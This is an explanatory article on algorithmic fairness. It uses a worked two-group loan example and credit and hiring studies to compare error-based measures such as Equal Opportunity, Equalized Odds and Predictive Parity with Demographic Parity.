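# Error-Based Fairness Measures and How They Differ from Demographic Parity

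## Classifiers, confusion matrices and base rates

Error-based fairness measures are statistics for checking whether an automated decision procedure makes mistakes equally often for different groups of people, such as men and women or applicants of different races. To compute one, an auditor needs to know what the procedure decided about each person and what turned out to be true. For a bank's loan decisions, that means knowing whom the bank approved and who repaid. The best-known measures are Equal Opportunity and Equalized Odds, which require equal error rates across groups, and Predictive Parity, which requires approvals to be correct equally often in every group. Demographic Parity, by contrast, requires only that the bank approve the same share of each group, so an auditor can check it without knowing who repaid.

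Researchers in educational testing worked with similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning. The current literature began to grow rapidly in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate it did white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both observations were correct, which is possible because they concern different fractions calculated from the same table of counts.

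### Scores, thresholds and groups

A classifier is a rule that uses what a decision-maker knows about a person to guess something the decision-maker does not know. A binary classifier outputs Ŷ = 1 if it selects the person (for a loan, an interview, a fraud investigation) and Ŷ = 0 if it does not. It guesses the outcome Y, which is 1 if the event in question happened and 0 otherwise. In practice Y is the *recorded* outcome, and someone has to choose what to record. In the US Federal Reserve credit data that *Classification* analyzes, a person counts as a bad borrower after falling 90 days behind on a single account, even if they pay every other bill on time.

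Before making a decision, most classifiers compute a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of a positive outcome. For *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained such a model on a standard dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. One applicant, whom they call Alice, wanted to borrow 1,567 Deutschmarks for a television, and the model estimated an 88% chance that she had good credit.

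The second step is to pick a threshold and approve everyone whose score reaches it. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, call the result a threshold classifier. The best threshold depends on how much mistakes cost. *Classification* gives the example of a bad loan that costs the lender six times what a good loan earns. That lender can expect to profit only from applicants whose chance of repaying is above 6/7, or about 0.86, so Alice would narrowly qualify. Raising the threshold generally reduces both good and bad approvals, as Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains. A lender can also set a different threshold for each group.

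A sensitive attribute, A, such as race or sex, defines the groups. The classifier need not use A as an input (COMPAS does not use race), but an auditor must know A to compare the groups.

### The loan example

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group 1, 60 applicants would repay a loan and 40 would default. In group 2, 30 would repay and 70 would default. The lender approves 48 of the repayers and 8 of the defaulters in group 1, and 24 of the repayers and 14 of the defaulters in group 2.

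A confusion matrix counts applicants by whether they repay and whether the lender approves them. Each group has its own matrix with four cells. True positives are repayers the lender approves, and false negatives are repayers it refuses. False positives are defaulters it approves, and true negatives are defaulters it refuses.

| | Approved (Ŷ = 1) | Refused (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1**, would repay (Y = 1) | 48 true positives | 12 false negatives | 60 |
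| **Group 1**, would default (Y = 0) | 8 false positives | 32 true negatives | 40 |
| **Group 1**, all | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| **Group 2**, would repay (Y = 1) | 24 true positives | 6 false negatives | 30 |
| **Group 2**, would default (Y = 0) | 14 false positives | 56 true negatives | 70 |
| **Group 2**, all | 38 | 62 | 100 |

A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the right-hand cells of a real loan matrix are partly guesswork. In their loan example in *Fairness Metrics*, Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) assume that everyone's outcome is known, as it would be if every applicant got a loan. The numbers above depend on the same assumption.

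The matrix gives six rates. Each is a fraction whose meaning depends on which people the denominator counts. TP, FP, FN and TN stand for the counts in the four cells.

| Rate | Fraction | Among whom | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | all applicants | 60/100 = 0.60 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | all applicants | 56/100 = 0.56 | 38/100 = 0.38 |
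| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | those who would repay | 48/60 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | those who would default | 8/40 = 0.20 | 14/70 = 0.20 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | those approved | 48/56 = 0.86 | 24/38 = 0.63 |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | those refused | 12/44 = 0.27 | 6/62 = 0.10 |

The base rate describes the applicants and does not depend on what the lender does. The other five rates describe the lender's decisions; two are the same for both groups and three differ. In both groups, applicants who would repay have an 80% chance of approval, and those who would default have a 20% chance. But the lender approves 56% of group 1 and 38% of group 2. Of the applicants it approves, 86% repay in group 1 and 63% in group 2. Of those it turns away, more than a quarter in group 1 would have repaid, compared with about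 a tenth in group 2.

Several of these rates have complements with their own names. The false negative rate is 1 minus the TPR, and the false discovery rate is 1 minus precision. An author can report either rate in a pair, since two groups with equal TPRs must also have equal false negative rates.

Mixing up denominators is a more serious error, and it occurs in good sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by the number *predicted* to have it. That fraction is the false discovery rate. In the loan example, it is 8/56, or 0.14, for group 1 and 14/38, or 0.37, for group 2. An auditor who used it would report a large gap in false positive rates when the actual rate is 0.20 for both groups.

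### Why the base rate matters

The lender approves four in five repayers and one in five defaulters in both groups, so the gaps in selection rate and precision must come from somewhere else. They come from the mix of applicants. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write the selection rate as a weighted average:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

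The approval rate is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56 in group 1 and 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38 in group 2. Precision is the first term divided by the whole sum, which is 0.48/0.56 ≈ 0.86 in group 1 and 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63 in group 2. Precision is lower in group 2 because defaulters outnumber repayers by seven to three, so approving one defaulter in five means approving 14 defaulters and 24 repayers per 100 applicants.

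Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, isolate the effect of the base rate with an invented parole example. They start with 1,000 women, half of whom fail on parole, and an algorithm that misclassifies 40% of the failures and 40% of the successes. For men, they double the counts of correctly and incorrectly classified failures and keep the counts for successes the same. Both error rates stay at 40%, because doubling both counts for failures doesn't change the proportion misclassified. But 25% of predicted failures and 57% of predicted successes are wrong among men, compared with 40% of each among women.

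In the loan example, error rates are equal but precision differs, so an auditor who checked only error rates would miss the gap. Precision can also be nearly equal while an error rate differs. Verma and Rubin compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women in the German data. Their model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women. The TPR was 0.86 for both sexes and precision was nearly the same (0.73 for men, 0.74 for women), but the FPR was 0.70 for men and 0.55 for women. Men with bad credit were therefore much more likely than women with bad credit to be classified as creditworthy, which an auditor who checked only precision would have missed.

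All these figures also depend on which outcome the analyst labels "positive". In the loan example it is repayment, a good outcome for the applicant. Berk and colleagues instead use the label for failure on parole, and analysts who predict default often use it for default. *Classification* warns that this reverses the meaning of false positives and false negatives and is a common source of confusion. If the lender relabelled default as the positive outcome and refusal as the matching prediction, a false positive would be a creditworthy person turned away, and the two error rates would swap. Precision would become the share of refused applicants who would in fact default, which is 32/44 (0.73) in group 1 and 56/62 (0.90) in group 2. Group 2 would then have the higher precision instead of the lower, even though no decision has changed.

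### ROC curves

A single threshold gives each group one FPR and one TPR. Loosening the threshold raises both, and plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the loan example, both groups are at the same point, with an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.80. Their curves could still differ, and the lender might need a different threshold for each group to reach that point.

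### What "error-based" covers

The term "error-based" has a wide and a narrow use. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which presents an open-source toolkit for fairness audits, applies it to group metrics that require the true outcome, and lists the false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission rates. It contrasts these four with "distributional" metrics, such as the selection rate, which use only the decisions. The survey *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) likewise groups error rates and predictive value together as error-based constructs. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a study of face recognition, reserves the term for gaps in false positive and false negative rates, which would leave precision out. The wide use is more helpful for a comparison with Demographic Parity because it separates measures that need true outcomes from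 those that don't.

Measures in the wide family still differ in direction. To compute a TPR or an FPR, an auditor starts from people whose outcome is known and looks back at what the lender decided. To compute precision, the auditor starts from the people the lender approved and looks at what they did afterwards. Berk and colleagues call an error measured the first way "conditional procedure error" and one measured the second way "conditional use error". They chose "use" because an official who relies on a risk assessment knows the prediction but not the outcome.

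The direction affects which outcomes the auditor has to collect. Precision requires outcomes only for approved applicants, which a lender collects in the ordinary course of business. TPR and FPR also require outcomes for refused applicants, which the lender never sees. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a TPR gap computed on accepted applicants alone is always zero. In the loan example, the lender's repayment records would contain 48 repayers from group 1 and 24 from group 2, all of them approved, so the TPR would be 1 in both groups no matter how many applicants the lender refused who would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues leave Demographic Parity out of their study because a lender can estimate selection rates directly from its own decisions.

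## Demographic Parity: equal selection rates

A classifier satisfies Demographic Parity when every group has the same selection rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for all groups a and b

The lender in the loan example fails Demographic Parity because it approves 56% of group 1 and 38% of group 2. Under Demographic Parity, the people selected have the same mix of groups as the people who applied. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes it this way, under the name statistical parity. In the loan example, group 2 makes up half of the applicants but only 38 of the 94 approvals, or 40%.

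The condition also has a version for scores, which *Classification* calls independence. It requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group. Any single threshold then gives equal selection rates, but a lender can make them unequal by setting a different threshold for each group.

Real selection rates almost never match exactly, so auditors can set a maximum difference between the highest and lowest rates, or a minimum ratio of the lowest to the highest. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, describes functions for both. In the loan example, the difference is 0.18 and the ratio is 0.38/0.56 ≈ 0.68. If the auditor requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the lender has to approve 45 people in group 2 instead of 38.

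The difference between two selection rates can give a very different impression from their ratio. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by 0.01, but their ratio is 0.5. The ratio also depends on which decision the auditor counts. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has a comfortable approval ratio of 0.92, but it refuses the second group five times as often.

### Two ways to reach the same rate

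Demographic Parity requires equal selection rates but doesn't specify how to achieve them. The lender could lower the threshold for group 2 until 56 people pass, or raise it for group 1 until only 38 do. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) note in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that deliberately treating groups differently is one way to equalize their results.

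Suppose the lender keeps group 1's approvals unchanged and raises group 2's to 56. It could lower the threshold on a predictive score and approve 28 repayers and 28 defaulters. Or it could ignore the applications and pick 56 people at random. On average, that would approve 56% of each type, or about 17 of the 30 repayers and 39 of the 70 defaulters.

| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | Precision |
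|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1**, unchanged | 48 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| **Group 2**, careful choice | 28 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Group 2**, lottery | about 17 | about 39 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Both methods satisfy demographic parity, with a selection-rate ratio of 1. But a group 2 applicant who would repay has a 93% chance of getting a loan under one method and a 56% chance under the other. A lender that approved 56 of the 70 defaulters and none of the repayers would also satisfy demographic parity.

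### The careless employer

Dwork and colleagues call the spiteful version a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which someone selects unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later. They also mention a milder variant in hiring, where some firms, knowing that auditors count interviews, apparently invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

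*Classification* describes a similar case, in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The second group then performs worse on the job and acquires a bad track record. This can happen without malice, because the company may have more data about the group it has always hired from. The textbook compares this to the "glass cliff", where firms tend to appoint women and people of color as chief executives when the firm is already struggling, then replace them with white men when the firm does badly.

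In the loan example, 8 of the 56 borrowers in group 1 default, compared with about 39 of the 56 in group 2 under the lottery. If the lender chose group 2's borrowers carefully, 28 would still default, mostly because the group has only 30 repayers for 56 loans. Even a lender that meets Demographic Parity in good faith can therefore give group 2 a worse record.

One reply is that Demographic Parity can be combined with other criteria. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) combines it with maximum utility, so the decision-maker picks the most useful way of equalizing selection rates. A lender that wants its money back would then choose the 28 repayers over the 17. This prevents careless selection, but it doesn't stop a lender willing to lose money to make a group look bad.

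Dwork and colleagues propose a stricter remedy that keeps equal selection rates and also requires similar treatment for similar members of the same group. They match members of the protected group to members of the other group who resemble them as closely as possible, which makes it hard to pick the wrong people on purpose. Someone has to supply a measure of how similar two applicants are, though, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

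Another reply is that every group statistic has this weakness. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, reexamined the arguments against Demographic Parity, including those of Dwork and colleagues, and judged the case against it "rather weak". According to *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022), Räz also pointed out that a decision-maker can gerrymander Equalized Odds and calibration, which means satisfying them formally while treating some people unfairly. For example, the original lender refuses 6 of the 30 repayers in group 2, which gives that group the same true positive rate as group 1, 0.80. If exactly six of those 30 repayers were immigrants, the lender could refuse all six for being immigrants without changing its error rates. The 2023 journal version of *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* proves that individual fairness, the principle of treating similar people similarly, can be gerrymandered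 too.

Räz's reply rebuts those who reject Demographic Parity because a bad actor can satisfy it, but it doesn't show that all measures are equally easy to satisfy in bad faith. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes Demographic Parity as particularly easy to game. The lottery shows why, since the lender satisfied Demographic Parity without reading any applications from group 2. To match group 1's TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.20, the lender would have had to tell repayers from defaulters in group 2.

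Dwork and colleagues raise two further objections. In the first, the most talented students of one group go into engineering while those of another go into finance. An organization that recruits only from economics can take equal shares of both groups and still miss the best people in the first group. In the second, an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of two groups, but picks people likely to be interested from one group and people very unlikely to be interested from the other, so the groups don't benefit equally.

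### The case for equal shares

The positive argument for Demographic Parity has three premises: selection benefits the person selected, every group has an equal claim to that benefit and so should receive a share proportional to its size, and the selection rate measures how much of the benefit each group receives. If all three hold, selection rates should be equal across groups.

The second premise needs the most support, because a lender will say that people who repay have a better claim to a loan than people who don't. The usual defence is that the groups are equally able and biased measurement makes them look different. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) extend this defence to groups that differ in ability, but only because of injustice. Suppose two groups are born with the same potential to become good salespeople, but members of the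 poorer group have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. The poorer group ends up less qualified. If people should not be disadvantaged by things they aren't responsible for, an employer has a reason to hire from both groups at the same rate.

Hertweck and colleagues then give a case where equal potential plus injustice isn't enough to justify Demographic Parity. Because of discrimination, one group lives near factories whose pollution gives its children a higher risk of a severe congenital disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a test identifies with perfect accuracy which children will need it. Doctors who follow the test treat the polluted group more often, which violates Demographic Parity. Yet nobody has a complaint, because those who need the treatment get it and the others avoid the migraines. Any move toward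 equal rates would harm someone without helping anyone else.

Their second case, by contrast, supports demographic parity. After a flood, a system sends rescue drones to wherever they are likely to save the most lives. One group lives mostly in the dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, so a member of the city group might be ten times as likely to be rescued as a member of the suburban group. Although injustice did not cause this difference in where people live, Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness calls for equal chances of rescue, since everyone equally deserves to be saved. They accept that the number of lives saved matters too, and would settle for a compromise between the two goals.

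What separates the cases, as I would put it in terms of the first premise, is whether selection helps everyone who gets it.

 

Rescue benefits every flood victim equally, but the treatment harms a child who doesn't need it. A loan is more like the treatment, because it can harm a borrower who defaults. When the lender carefully raises approvals in group 2 from 38 to 56, 4 of the 18 added borrowers repay and 14 default. Hertweck and colleagues make the same point about students admitted to a university that is too demanding for them. The argument for equal shares is probably stronger for job interviews, which do little harm to unsuccessful candidates.

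Räz also argues that Demographic Parity has a distinctive role in judging fairness. An example from Dwork and colleagues, who criticize the measure, supports him. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of the minority fall into a low credit band, along with 10% of the majority. A lender that wants to avoid the minority replaces the modest loan offer for the low band with a hostile message. The lender treats people with similar credit alike but still drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. Comparing selection rates would reveal this disparity.

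### The four-fifths rule and hiring audits

Demographic Parity has had the most practical influence in hiring, partly because employers, like lenders, never see outcomes for the people they reject. The other reason is that Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended it.

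Federal guidelines turned this into a rule of thumb in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group, the practice may have an adverse impact. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule and also requires a z-score of at least 1.96 for statistical significance. If the lender were an employer, it would fail both tests, with a ratio of 0.68 and a z-score of about 2.55. With the same rates but only 50 applicants per group, the z-score would be about 1.80, which is not statistically significant.

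An employer that fails the rule can still defend its selection practice by showing that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. This second stage therefore considers whether the people selected can do the work, which Demographic Parity does not. Fairlearn warns that the rule is not valid outside US federal employment law, and that passing it doesn't make a model fair. Vendors of hiring software nonetheless treat the rule as a hard constraint, according to research that Hertweck and colleagues cite.

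An employer also takes a legal risk if it corrects its selection rates by treating groups differently. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had refused to promote white firefighters because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit from black and Hispanic candidates.

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, auditors of hiring software compare selection rates across groups. They report impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Bommasani and colleagues note that the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them.

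On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact cases and revoked earlier presidential actions that recognized this kind of liability. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and as of late 2026 Title VII and the court precedents remain in place. Rejected applicants can still sue, so employers still have a reason to calculate the ratio. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the order's effect on future employment discrimination policy was unclear.

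### The 2026 Stanford hiring study

A Stanford-led study by Bommasani and colleagues shows how much the result of a selection-rate audit depends on which data the auditor pools. They used data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, covering about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each position, a model scores how applicants play and recommends those who score above 0.5. Employers then decide whom to interview or hire, and usually reject people the model did not recommend.

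Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling positions is wrong because US guidelines apply to each job separately. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the pooled rates for men and women could still be equal.

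They therefore compared recommendation rates within each position, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They also corrected for false positives from running hundreds of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
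| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Pooling can also mislead in the opposite direction. Fairlearn cites graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in 1973, where men were more likely than women to be admitted overall. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments, and only four of 85 departments showed a bias against them, while six showed a bias against men.

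The pymetrics results are incomplete because only 40% of applicants reported their race, and the authors expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, goes further than the paper when it says the tools "increase racial bias". Supporting that claim would require comparing the tools with how the same employers screened applicants without them, which the study does not do.

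The rate in all these comparisons is the share of a racial group's applications that the model recommended, not the share of applicants whom employers hired or whom the model judged correctly. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance, so nobody can calculate from their results how often the models rejected people who would have done well. The models' training labels would not provide that rate either, because for each client pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. An error rate based on those labels would measure how well a model identifies people who play the games like current staff.

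## Equal Opportunity and Equalized Odds: equal error rates

Equal Opportunity compares groups by the kind of error rate that could not be calculated from the pymetrics data. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a stricter condition, Equalized Odds, because they considered Demographic Parity "seriously flawed".

A classifier satisfies Equal Opportunity when people with a positive outcome have the same chance of selection in every group:

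P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b) for all groups a and b

It satisfies Equalized Odds when this is also true of people with a negative outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1

Equal Opportunity therefore means equal TPRs, and Equalized Odds means equal TPRs and equal FPRs. An auditor can also require only equal FPRs, a condition Verma and Rubin list as "predictive equality", which is easy to confuse with Predictive Parity. The lender in the loan example satisfies all three conditions, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups.

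Equivalently, Equalized Odds requires Ŷ and A to be independent given Y. Once an auditor knows whether an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group tells them nothing more about whether the lender approved the loan. *Classification*, which calls the condition separation, motivates it by treating the outcome as a rough measure of merit. On this view, people who would repay have an equal claim to a loan, so their approval rates should be equal across groups, as should the approval rates of people who would default. The condition also applies to scores. If a score is independent of group given the outcome, using the same threshold for everyone satisfies Equalized Odds, whatever the threshold is.

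A classifier that made no mistakes would approve all 60 repayers in group 1 and all 30 in group 2. It would satisfy Equalized Odds and fail Demographic Parity. But a useless classifier can also satisfy Equalized Odds. A lender that approved everybody would satisfy it, and so would one that flipped a coin for every applicant, since both rates would be 0.5 in both groups.

### Which error to equalize

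The choice between TPR and FPR depends on whether selection is good or bad for the person selected. A lender that refuses someone who would have repaid makes a false negative error and denies them a benefit. The TPR is therefore the natural rate to compare for loans, jobs and university places. Being investigated for fraud is a burden, so the FPR, the share of innocent people the classifier flags, matters more there. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS also concerned false positives.

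Suppose the lender becomes less careful with group 2 and approves 24 repayers and 28 defaulters. The TPR is still 24/30 = 0.80, so the lender satisfies Equal Opportunity. The FPR is now 28/70 = 0.40, compared with 0.20 in group 1, so the lender fails Equalized Odds.

Relabelling default as the positive outcome would make the TPRs unequal and the FPRs equal for these same decisions. The TPR, now the share of defaulters refused, would be 0.80 in group 1 and 0.60 in group 2, while the FPR, now the share of creditworthy applicants refused, would be 0.20 in both. An analyst who required equal true positive rates from a model that predicts default would therefore be protecting defaulters rather than creditworthy applicants. It is safer to state the requirement in words, for example that creditworthy applicants should have the same chance of approval in every group.

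Hardt and colleagues present Equal Opportunity as a relaxation of Equalized Odds that does not constrain how the lender treats people who will default. This makes it easier to satisfy, even carelessly. For example, the lender could approve 80 people from group 2 at random. On average it would approve 24 of the 30 repayers, for a TPR of 0.80, along with 56 of the 70 defaulters. Equal Opportunity would hold, but group 2 would acquire the same kind of bad track record that careless hiring produces under Demographic Parity. The FPR condition in Equalized Odds rules this out, because group 2's FPR would be 0.80, which differs from group 1's.

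The name "equal opportunity" comes from political philosophy, and *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) connects the measure with the work of John Rawls. The measure is much narrower than the philosophical ideal. It compares only people who would repay, across groups, and does not account for why group 2 has only half as many of them.

### Equal accuracy

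Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, (TP + TN) / all. Two groups can have equal accuracy but different error rates. The original lender is right about 80 of the 100 applicants in each group. Suppose it instead approves only 10 repayers in group 2 and no defaulters. It is right about those 10 and all 70 defaulters, so its accuracy in group 2 is still 80%, but it now turns away two-thirds of the people in that group who would have repaid.

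| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| **Group 2**, original | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| **Group 2**, more defaulters approved | 24 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| **Group 2**, very strict | 10 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is a weighted average of the lender's success with repayers and its success with defaulters:

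accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR)

Defaulters make up 70% of group 2, so a lender can offset the accuracy it loses by refusing repayers if it also refuses more defaulters. It could refuse the whole group and still be right 70% of the time.

Equalized Odds does not guarantee equal accuracy either. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 in both groups, accuracy would be 0.82 in group 1 and 0.76 in group 2. The original lender has equal accuracy only because it happens to be right about 80% of both repayers and defaulters, so the proportions of each in a group don't affect its accuracy. Hardt and colleagues write that Equalized Odds enforces equally high accuracy in all groups. This is true within repayers and within defaulters, but not of overall accuracy.

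Gajane and Pechenizkiy describe another condition they call disparate mistreatment as equal misclassification rates across groups, and treat it as equivalent to Equal Opportunity. If the misclassification rate is the share of all applicants the lender misjudges, the very strict lender is a counterexample to this equivalence.

### Making a classifier comply

Hardt and colleagues change how a trained model's scores are turned into decisions, without changing the model itself. Their decision rule uses an applicant's score and group and, if necessary, a random draw. Deriving the rule requires recorded outcomes, but applying it to new applicants does not.

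For Equal Opportunity, a lender can proceed as follows:

1. Collect past cases with a score, a group and a recorded outcome.
2. For each group, calculate the TPR at every possible threshold.
3. Choose a target TPR and look up the threshold that produces it in each group.
4. Calculate the expected profit, and repeat with other targets until no target does better.

The result is one threshold per group. If the ROC curves are continuous, a threshold exists for every target TPR, so no randomization is needed.

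Equalized Odds is harder to satisfy than Equal Opportunity because the groups must also have the same FPR. Changing a group's threshold moves the lender along that group's ROC curve, so two groups can match on both rates only where their curves meet. The curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

A lender can solve this by randomizing some decisions. It sets two thresholds for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. The group's true and false positive rates are then weighted averages of the rates at the two thresholds. This lets the lender reach any point between the group's ROC curve and the diagonal of random guessing. It can therefore satisfy Equalized Odds at any such point that lies under every group's curve.

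The same method works when the lender has only a yes-or-no prediction. The version of the lender that approves 24 repayers and 28 defaulters in group 2 has an FPR of 0.40 there and 0.20 in group 1. Without a better model, it cannot separate repayers from defaulters in group 2 more accurately, but it can make its decisions about group 1 worse. Suppose that in group 1 it refuses a random one in 15 of the people it would have approved and approves a random four in 15 of those it would have refused. On average, it then approves 48 repayers and 16 defaulters in group 1.

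| | Group 1 TPR | Group 1 FPR | Group 2 TPR | Group 2 FPR | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 36 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 44 |

The lender now satisfies Equalized Odds. Decisions in group 2 haven't changed, and the lender has made eight more bad loans in group 1. If a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, this is the most profitable way to comply using those predictions. If a default costs more than about 1.6 times what a repaid loan earns, the lender would do better to refuse everyone in both groups.

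In general, the best achievable TPR at any given FPR is that of the group with the lowest curve, so the worst-predicted group limits performance for everyone. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive, because the decision-maker can raise the limit only by predicting better for that group, though whether it distributes the burden of uncertainty fairly is a separate question. They recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

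Random draws can also give two people with the same score and group different decisions. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely available tool for this kind of adjustment. Otherwise identical runs gave different results until Narla fixed the seed for the tool's own random draws.

A reader might suspect that adjusting a finished model is a poor substitute for training a fair one. Hardt and colleagues prove that nothing is lost if the score is the best possible one, meaning the true probability of a positive outcome given everything known about the person. Adjusting that score gives the best classifier among all those that satisfy Equalized Odds, and the same goes for Equal Opportunity. For an imperfect score R̂ and the best possible score R*, they prove that

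expected loss ≤ smallest possible loss under the constraint + 2√2 × d(R̂, R*)

Here d is the largest gap, across all thresholds, groups and outcomes, between the share of people in a given group with a given outcome who score above the threshold on R̂ and the share who do on R*. If d is 0.01 and no mistake has a loss above 1, the extra loss is at most about 0.03 per person. This guarantee is relative to the best compliant classifier, which may itself be bad if one group is very hard to predict.

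The other drawback is that the lender has to know each applicant's group and apply a different threshold to it. *Classification* calls this a common objection, and such thresholds may be illegal in lending. Training methods can avoid this drawback. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built a general-purpose model for data in tables that predicts on a new table without further training. They trained its internal representation of a person to carry as little information as possible about whichever attribute the user marks as sensitive in the labelled examples. The user does not have to supply that attribute for new applicants. In tests on 132 tasks, they report improvements of 32–75% in Demographic Parity, Equal Opportunity and Equalized Odds over the strongest comparable model, with a 2–11% loss in accuracy. The gaps shrank but did not disappear,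 whereas group-specific thresholds can in principle close a gap completely.

### The 2016 credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and the groups were Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people. They used the same broad definition of default as *Classification*, which is being 90 days behind on any one account.

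Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, and at that score 82% of people did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting. For this lender, approving a defaulter costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing a non-defaulter. They then calculated the most profitable policy under each of several rules.

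| Policy | What has to be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal Opportunity | Share of non-defaulters who qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized Odds | Share of non-defaulters who qualify, and share of defaulters who qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic Parity | Share of the whole group who qualify | 69.8% |

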